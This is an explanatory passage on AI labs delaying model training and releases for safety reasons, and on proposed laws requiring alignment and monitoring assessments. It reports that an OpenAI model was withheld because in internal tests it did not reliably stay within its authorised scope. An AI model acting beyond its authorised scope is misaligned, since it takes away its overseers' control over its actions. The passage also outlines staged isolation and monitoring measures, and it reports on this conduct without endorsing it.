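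OpenAI followed this pattern in September, when it shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had restricted access to a model over concerns about misuse, but it withheld Astra over concerns about the model's own behaviour. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, accordingly sets out different protections for each stage. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them during internal use, and adds protection against misuse at release.

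Delay is also becoming more common. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports that this delayed the start of training from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is a different restriction because a company can train a model without releasing it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

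He also called for laws that would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new model or using it internally. Under these laws, regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. They would need to decide whether to block a model that poses one unacceptable risk but reduces another.
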